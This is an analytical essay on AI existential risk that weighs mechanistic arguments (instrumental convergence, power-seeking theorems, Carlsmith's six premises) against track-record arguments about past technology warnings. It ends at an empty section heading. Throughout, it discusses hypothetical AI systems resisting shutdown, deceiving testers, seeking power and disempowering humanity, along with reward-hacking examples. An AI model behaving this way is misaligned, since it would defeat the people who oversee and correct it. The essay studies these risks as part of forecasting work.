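# Mechanistic and track-record arguments about AI risk: why they rarely engage each other and how to combine them

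## Two ways to argue about AI catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. They usually argue for this by describing how it would happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, and a system that learns to score well may end up pursuing goals that nobody intended, as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in a Toronto lecture reported by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it controls a great deal and nobody can switch it off, as Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on his blog Cold Takes. The system might therefore turn to power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help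 with its goals. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the chain of events ends with AI systems disempowering humanity. This is a mechanistic argument, one that says an outcome is likely because a described chain of causes would produce it. More careful authors break the chain into separate premises and put a probability on each.

Many sceptics reply with a track-record argument, which does not address the chain. It holds that a prediction is probably wrong (or right) because similar predictions were. These sceptics point out that people have always predicted doom from new technology and the world is still here. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes AI as "the latest in a series of panics", all of them wrong, and cites the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine. In *Why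 AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He drew on Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old news clippings of such alarm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has wondered whether today's statements about extinction will one day appear there too.

By late 2026 the two sides were giving very different accounts of AI risk. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, told a Toronto audience in November that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development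 goes as fast as it can, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". He told an interviewer that the risk for the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Two months earlier, the political scientist John Mueller had placed such fears in a long line of alarms, from the interwar belief that the next war would wipe out European civilisation to Hans Morgenthau's 1979 announcement that a nuclear world war was coming and could not be prevented (Mueller 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*).

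Christiano and Mueller do not quite contradict each other. Christiano's claim depends on a chain of causes, and the way to test it is to look for a link that breaks. Mueller is asking how often claims of this kind come true, which one can investigate without knowing how AI works. A person could accept both that most predictions of technological doom fail and that nobody has yet found a broken link in this one. Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), is the fullest recent version of the track-record argument, yet he concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which deserves a hearing apart from the general pattern. He closes by urging readers to hold out for a better mechanistic argument, one that covers every step.

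### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew the same distinction for project planning in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency. They separated singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first includes its author, style and plot, and the second includes how many copies novels sell. They called forecasting from the parts of the problem an "internal approach" and treating the problem as one of many an "external approach". These are now known as the inside view and the outside view.

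The standard illustration is a team Kahneman belonged to in 1976, which was writing a curriculum on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that about a year into the project, he asked everyone to write down how many months they still needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had eventually given up, and that he could not recall any of the rest finishing in less than seven years or taking more than ten. He also could not think of any way in which this team was better than the others, and said it was, if anything, slightly below average. The team finished about eight years later.

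The expert already knew these statistics when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's, but he had not connected the two until Kahneman prompted him. The team then "noted and promptly set aside" his statistics, as people usually do with base rates, Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In a passage that *McKinsey Quarterly* excerpted, he wrote that the accuracy of the outside view in this case was "surely a fluke" and did not prove the method, which a forecaster can expect to give a roughly correct estimate. Planners have since made the method routine as "reference class forecasting", which the American Planning Association endorsed for public works in 2005, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

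A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, in this example the other curriculum teams. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurs within that class, so the base rate for giving up is 40%.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for why the team's inside view was so wrong is partly arithmetic. Any single cause of delay is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses each. But with ten independent causes, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For the same reason, inside views of AI can either understate or overstate the risk. A developer's plan for keeping a system under control is an inside view, and it fails if any of its parts does. A story of AI takeover is also an inside view, and if it requires ten independent steps, each with a 90% probability, the chance that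 all ten occur is only about 35%.

The outside view has its own difficulty, because anyone who cites a base rate has to choose a reference class. For a book, the class could be other books by the author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives more reliable statistics about less similar things. For AI, the candidates differ much more. The class could be every prophecy of the end of the world, popular fears about technology (which Landau-Taylor dates only from the First World War), or perhaps just the warnings from a technology's own inventors.

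Kahneman and Tversky did not ask forecasters to throw the inside view away. They gave a formula for mixing the two. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000, and suppose that, given two manuscripts, the editor could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and let the editor keep six-tenths of the distance between the average and the hunch:

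4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no skill at all would have to answer 4,000 for every book.

They acknowledged that their procedure has limits. Some problems, they thought, are essentially unique, with hardly any relevant past cases, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They also granted that the procedure will almost never predict an outcome more extreme than any previously observed. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few such outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations the false alarms outweigh the benefit. An AI catastrophe would be the sort of outcome the procedure misses. It is doubtful that their defence applies there, at least as a guide to action, because they were thinking of book sales and budgets, where people survive their mistakes.

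"Outside view" originally meant forecasting from the results of similar cases, and only that sense matters for track records. People now also use it for deferring to other people's opinions, or for looking at oneself as a stranger would. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records proposals to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view".

### Bayes' rule

The editor's formula works for quantities. For the probability that a claim is true, the usual tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. The prior is the probability that a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

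new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the smoke alarm in a flat has gone off 20 times in ten years, 19 times because of toast or steam and once because of a fire. It goes off again. Before investigating, the tenant should put the chance of a fire at about 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. Then the tenant smells burning plastic. Suppose this smell accompanies 60% of real fires and 3% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 3 = 20, so the new odds are 20 to 19, and the probability of a fire is just over 51%.

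The false alarms still matter after the tenant notices the smell. A tenant who ignored them and started from even odds would have reached 95% on the same evidence, while one who ignored the smell would have stayed at 5% and not got up.

The base rate is the prior in this example, but it doesn't have to be. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base rates, which are a particular kind of information, from priors, which are whatever information came earlier. If the tenant had noticed the smell before remembering the alarm's history, the smell would have been part of the prior and the history would have been the new evidence. Done correctly, the calculation gives the same result in either order. So a researcher who has spent ten years on the mechanisms of AI risk and a historian who has spent ten years on failed prophecies have no justification for reaching different conclusions merely because of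 what each learned first.

The likelihood ratio is harder to estimate for AI. The tenant could in principle count how often plastic burns in real fires and in false alarms. Treating a mechanistic argument as evidence in the same way requires judging how much more often true warnings come with a convincing causal argument than false ones do. Landau-Taylor's reading of the past suggests a low ratio, because he finds that the intellectuals who start these scares usually reason soundly within their assumptions, yet their predictions fail anyway. Someone who thinks most past warnings rested on much flimsier reasoning than the case for AI risk will choose a higher ratio.

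### The warning record and the outcome record

Now suppose the flat had two fires in those ten years, and the alarm failed to go off during one of them. A tenant deciding whether to get up when the alarm sounds needs to know that 1 alarm in 20 was real, but an insurer setting a premium needs the rate of fires, which was two in ten years. The 20 alarms don't include the fire that the alarm missed, and no number of false alarms shows that the wiring is sound.

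Technologies have a warning record and an outcome record. The warning record is whether past warnings about technologies proved true. The outcome record is how often technologies have caused a given harm, whether or not anyone warned of it. Track-record arguments draw on the warning record, but people who make them sometimes conclude from it how dangerous technology is, which requires evidence from the outcome record. Andreessen does keep the two separate, conceding right after his list of panics that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes.

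The distinction between the record of predictions and the record of outcomes matters for harms smaller than human extinction. For extinction it seems to make no difference, because both records contain zero cases. Between the wars, some people predicted that the bombing of cities would destroy civilisation. Bombers later burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. The prediction was false as stated, yet these bombings are among the century's worst entries in the record of outcomes. Landau-Taylor credits the forecasters with foreseeing the general form of the bombing, but holds that they greatly overrated its strategic effect.

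Predictions about pollution are harder to judge. Wealthy countries cleaned up their air and rivers after the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor treats this as industry solving its problems, and counts it against those who predicted a poisoned planet. But some of the warnings may have been right about what would happen if nobody acted, and people then acted. Mueller himself quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If some predictions of doom failed because people acted, then just counting failures makes the people who issued them look worse than they were.

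Someone may find both Christiano and Mueller persuasive, but whether to support slowing AI down, or how much to spend on making it safe, depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Deciding therefore requires a single probability, for a stated outcome over a stated period. Whoever gives that probability should be able to defend it to both men by explaining how much Christiano's chain of causes and Mueller's list of failed prophecies count against each other.

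## Setting out the mechanistic argument step by step

The idea that power helps with almost any goal is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, which means that the same few means serve many different ends. The simplest example is staying switched on. As Tarsney (2025) puts it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrowing a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If instrumental convergence holds, we can predict part of what an AI system will do without knowing its ultimate goals.

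Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the usefulness of power is far from enough to show that AI would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can find power useful without pursuing it, or can pursue a little and stop. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that many authors define instrumental convergence as the claim that power is useful, then treat that claim as implying that agents will pursue power.

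### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to give the idea a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which a machine-learning conference published in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves around a finite map of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of moving that collects as much reward as possible. They fixed the map, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policies had in common.

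In a toy map, an agent can end up permanently in one of three places: shutdown, room A or room B. It can shut down at once or enter a corridor that leads to both rooms. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it will head for whichever final state has the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so most reward functions favour staying on. With 99 rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of cases.

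Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the possibilities that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of all those that follow another. Then, on maps that meet certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The proof pairs each arrangement that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, by swapping some of the rewards.

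"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward. A state that offers a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The result also applies to Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the score, most reward functions still favour avoiding the ghosts.

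Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

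Thorstad objects to the counting itself, arguing that training does not shuffle an AI system's preferences. A man who helps an old lady across the road could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of shuffling his preferences would have him commit a crime. That doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not shuffle his preferences.

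He also proposes adding Dreamland to the map, replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. This seems a sound objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But the theorem still shows that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a human-like survival instinct, which some sceptics had doubted.

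Other philosophers have used ordinary decision theory instead of Turner's framework, with mixed results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.) The agent would also be biased towards choices that give it more choices later, but those tend to make the future less predictable, so this bias can conflict with the first. Gallow writes that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given decision. He also argues that disempowering humanity might reduce the agent's later options, since it would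 have fewer others to deal with.

Tarsney is more sympathetic. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But few real choices are like this. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will take the veto, which guarantees a good result, whereas the boost gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about getting one particular outcome will take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So nobody can say which option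 gives more power, in a sense that predicts choices, without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents of the kind Tarsney models would want that, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. If AI systems instead face many rivals and none could gain that much power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. So the strength of the theoretical case depends partly on how far ahead of everyone else an AI system could get, which decision theory can't settle.

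The argument also depends on what training does to goals. Developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that a language model understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to experiment on if that were the fastest way to cure cancer, and it said no, for the correct moral reasons. But his test shows only that the model could give the right answer, and there is better evidence in what AI systems have done when nobody was asking them about ethics.

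### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the whole chain for the funder Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He then gave each of six premises a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it were true. By 2070:

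1. Developers will be able to build such systems at a cost they can afford: 65%.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.
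5. This will grow until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The first two premises together come to 52%, the first three to 21%, the first four to 14%, and all six to about 5%.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any conditions, because developers select systems for their measured behaviour and don't directly control or understand their goals. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the conditions it will meet, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system also has to look worth deploying. It might do so by deceiving its testers, though they will be watching for deception, or by being so profitable that a company overestimates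 its ability to control it.

A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control that premise 5 describes. He expected earlier failures to prompt recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements, and noted that countries have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. But he was still pessimistic about coordination, because the least cautious developers put pressure on the others.

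He called his numbers unstable. Low values for every premise gave an overall probability of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Modest changes to his original figures bring the estimate close to that level. Someone who treated the first two premises as certain and kept his other figures would reach 9.9%. So would someone who kept his figures for the first two and raised only the next three, to 50%, 80% and 50%.

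Carlsmith also stated two outside-view doubts. The first was that his argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he sensed that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways the people discussing them never considered. The second was about his social circle, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues brought together by their concern about it, and he had chosen to work on it himself. He tried, "hazily", to account for both doubts in his probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% because most predictions of doom fail is partly counting the same doubt twice.

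### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, asks how humanity might survive rather than how it might be destroyed. It identifies four main ways and a difficulty with each.

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI. But progress has been fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into more.
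- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. That requires rivals in a race to agree to stop, and then to keep to the agreement.
- In alignment stories, extremely powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. They would still compete with people for resources, and might resist attempts to control them.
- In oversight stories, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. Here the difficulty is time, because small risks add up. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand years.

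Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. So the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 10% chance of failing gets 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A pessimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Their estimates for each story differ by a factor of nine, but their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 6,561.

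Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, they would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues' 5% is broader than Carlsmith's. They had a few thousand years in mind, while he stopped at 2070, and they included destruction by terrorists using AI, near-extinction, and a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

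Both layouts multiply a series of probabilities to get the chance of disaster, but the forecaster assesses different claims in each. Imagine someone who distrusts speculation about the future and gives every speculative claim a 30% chance. Faced with six premises like Carlsmith's, this person arrives at 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. Faced with four survival stories, the same person, having learned nothing more about AI, gives each a 70% chance of failing and arrives at 0.7⁴, or 24%. Cappelen and colleagues present the shift to survival stories as an advantage because it obliges sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. It does expose assumptions that sceptics might otherwise leave unstated, but a sceptic could fairly answer that humanity has survived many things without anyone explaining in advance how it would.

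The number of steps also affects the final probability. Cappelen and colleagues allow for a fifth category, other survival stories, and giving it a 50% chance would halve the 6.25% to about 3%. Splitting one of Carlsmith's premises in two would also lower his total, unless the forecaster gave the two halves higher probabilities. Forecasters may not raise them enough, because people hesitate to call anything 95% likely.

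One person can check an estimate by setting out the argument in several ways and seeing whether the answers agree. Carlsmith condensed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the premises as claims that things would go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He doubted that this did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. People who had never seen any of the versions would provide a better test.

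### Are long chains of reasoning unreliable?

A detailed story is less likely than it feels, which may be why many sceptics distrust any argument with this many steps. Multiplying the probabilities already corrects for this, so Carlsmith's total is far below the probability of any single premise.

Some people who worry about AI think that the multiplication overcorrects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". They object partly because forecasters treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is the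 average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. If one safeguard fails, control is more likely to be hard, in which case the others will probably fail too.

Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. In practice, he acknowledged, it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after learning that they were true. Someone who knew that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power might think the next step much more likely than it seemed in 2021.

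Another reply is that catastrophe could come by other routes. AI systems might seek power even if they lacked one of the three abilities on Carlsmith's list, or a laboratory might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Given his own figures, the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. But he corrected for this by only a percentage point or two, and he said he would worry much less if one of the premises turned out to be false. Anyone who relies heavily on other routes ought to describe them, and the same questions then apply to each step of those routes.

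Neither reply improves the individual estimates. If all six are too high by a fifth, their product is about three times too high, and underestimates compound in the same way. The length of the chain is therefore a good reason to put a wide range around 5%. It is a reason to expect the true figure to be lower only if people who tell such stories usually overestimate the probability of each step, which we can check by looking at how similar stories turned out in the past.

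### What each step predicts

Carlsmith's later premises are harder to test than his earlier ones. People can measure what AI systems are able to do, and can observe whether they take more control than they were given when they have the chance. But whether institutions would correct a run of serious failures is mostly a judgement about society until the failures happen, and by then it may be too late to use the answer. The table shows his original 2021 percentages.

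| Step | What people could observe if it is true | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, planning AI is feasible (65%) | AI systems beat the best human experts at science, strategy or hacking, and carry out long plans | Experiment, plus extrapolation |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it (80%) | Buyers choose AI systems that plan and act by themselves over narrow tools | Judgement about society |
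| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%) | Systems pass their safety tests and then pursue unintended goals in new conditions, and fixes stop working as systems improve | Theory (instrumental convergence) and experiment |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage (65%) | Systems take money, computing power or access that nobody gave them, in incidents of increasing size | Experiment for the tendency, judgement about society for the response |
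| 5. The damage grows into disempowerment (40%) | Recalls, laws and agreements follow the incidents, but the next ones are worse | Judgement about society |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%) | Very little in advance, except what goals AI systems acquire | Moral theory |

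## Counting past warnings about technology

People who cite the record of past warnings usually list examples. Andreessen's essay for the investment firm a16z includes the fear that machines will cause mass unemployment, which he says has come back for hundreds of years without coming true. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), a report from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, adds fears about the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. It describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to the technology.

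These lists show that many people can be badly wrong about a new technology, so widespread alarm about AI is not much evidence that AI is dangerous. They don't show how often warnings fail, because the people who compiled them were looking for failures. Fifty false alarms would be a strong reason to distrust such warnings if there had been 55 in all, but not if there had been 500.

Pessimists Archive openly sets out to document "technophobia and moral panics", and its sponsors back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". A warning that proved right, such as an early one about asbestos, would not fit that purpose. Many of the fears it collects were also about fairly mild harms. Its newsletter has covered the campaigns against beepers and the Sony Walkman, and some Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, but none of these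 were fears of civilisational collapse or human extinction. Counting them as failed predictions of catastrophe overstates how many such predictions have failed.

Some of the warnings on such lists were partly right. The blogger algon33 points out that, among the warnings people like to mock, coffee houses did breed revolutionaries and machines did put textile workers out of work, though the benefits were larger than the people warning expected. Andreessen would answer that new machines have always led to more jobs at higher wages. He and algon33 could both be right, because a weaver who said that looms would take weavers' jobs was not predicting mass unemployment. Whether his warning counts as true or false depends on which of these predictions the person compiling the list attributes to him.

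Landau-Taylor's list in Palladium suits the AI question better, because every entry is a predicted end of civilisation that a large part of the public believed in. The entries before AI are the bombing of cities, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and global warming. Only some of these predictions have come due, so they can't be counted as eight failures out of eight. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. Both predictions had a deadline, and both were wrong. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) allowed up to a century for its predicted collapse, and that period has not ended.

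Nuclear winter is even harder to score. The prediction is that soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and billions of people would starve, and nobody can observe whether that is wrong without a large nuclear war. Landau-Taylor argues that the models behind it were poor. He writes that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. This evidence is relevant, but he is using it to criticize a mechanism, and a track record was supposed to make that kind of argument unnecessary.

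He only briefly mentions the scenarios that never frightened the general public, such as engineered pandemics and runaway nanotechnology. That is reasonable because he wants to explain why stories of doom are popular, but an estimate of how often such warnings come true would have to include the unpopular ones too.

### Warnings that people ignored

Someone with different interests can compile the opposite list. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, consists mostly of cases where an early warning led to no preventive action. In one case, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. In another, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, and some drivers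 were still using leaded petrol in 2021.

Cases like these refute the most sweeping track-record argument, that warnings about technology are always wrong. But they can't show how often warnings are right, because the contributors started from a harm and traced it back to the people who had foreseen it. They had little reason to include warnings that came to nothing. While preparing the first volume, the editors did ask industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

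Asbestos appears on both kinds of list. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* included the alarm over asbestos in schools. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, published the review as a "cautionary tale" about wasting resources on trivial risks.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to regulate things that turn out to be harmless. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count the alleged cases rather than just list them. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88. Four works supplied most of them, and the American Council on Science and Health's review alone contained more than a quarter.

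Two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, set out the full results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second *Late lessons* volume. They accept a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passes two tests. First, authorities must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Deciding to do more research does not count. Second, there must be "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, in later evidence that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers looked first at the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national agencies, and then at journal articles. Where these sources disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false.

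| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | 12.5% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | 4.5% | Saccharin |

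The most dramatic of the four false positives was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. The experts who advised Ford had made a track-record argument that no new strain had ever appeared without leading to a major epidemic, but that record was less impressive because it contained only a few cases.

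Saccharin is a case where a mechanism misled people. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does this through a process that seems to be irrelevant in humans, which regulators had no way of knowing at the time. American regulators also withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and they approved no new uses of irradiation on food until the 1980s. Reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. In the last case, the Department of Agriculture called for extra planting in 1971 because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before.

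Flu and leaf blight are natural diseases, so a count confined to warnings about technology would keep only two of the four.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that the fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that their criteria had made false alarms hard to find. He liked the idea of testing the precautionary principle against history, but objected that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, using standards that even a nonexistent risk could meet. They counted one risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, and others because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. For dioxin, he wrote, they relied on an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil.

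Cox seems to be right that the two verdicts required very different amounts of evidence. To show that an alarm was false, a critic needed high confidence that there was no harm, which scientists rarely express. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Evidence of some harm was enough to show that a risk was real, even if the harm was much smaller than people had feared. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although the official assessment they cite found no known damage to most forests. A warning that acid rain would kill forests across the country would have been mostly wrong.

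They acknowledge that their classification involved judgement and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also point out that courts, cost-benefit rules and pressure from industry make it hard for regulators to act on a weak warning. These obstacles would keep the number of mistaken regulations low even if many warnings were mistaken.

The table shows how much the definitions matter. If only the 28 real risks and the 4 false positives count as settled, 12.5% of the settled alarms were false. But a warning can be false whether or not a government acts on it. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and Hansen and Tickner leave this case out of their four only because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%. This slightly overstates the share, because the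 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users. A sceptic could also count the 32 undecided cases as false, because researchers had looked for clear evidence of harm and not found it. That would raise the share to 47 out of 75, or 63%.

These figures measure how reliable the critics' lists of false alarms are. They don't give the false-alarm rate for warnings in general, because critics had already picked out the 88 cases as false. If Hansen and Tickner are even roughly right, many of the supposed false alarms were real dangers, including the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

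### Thirty-one health warnings

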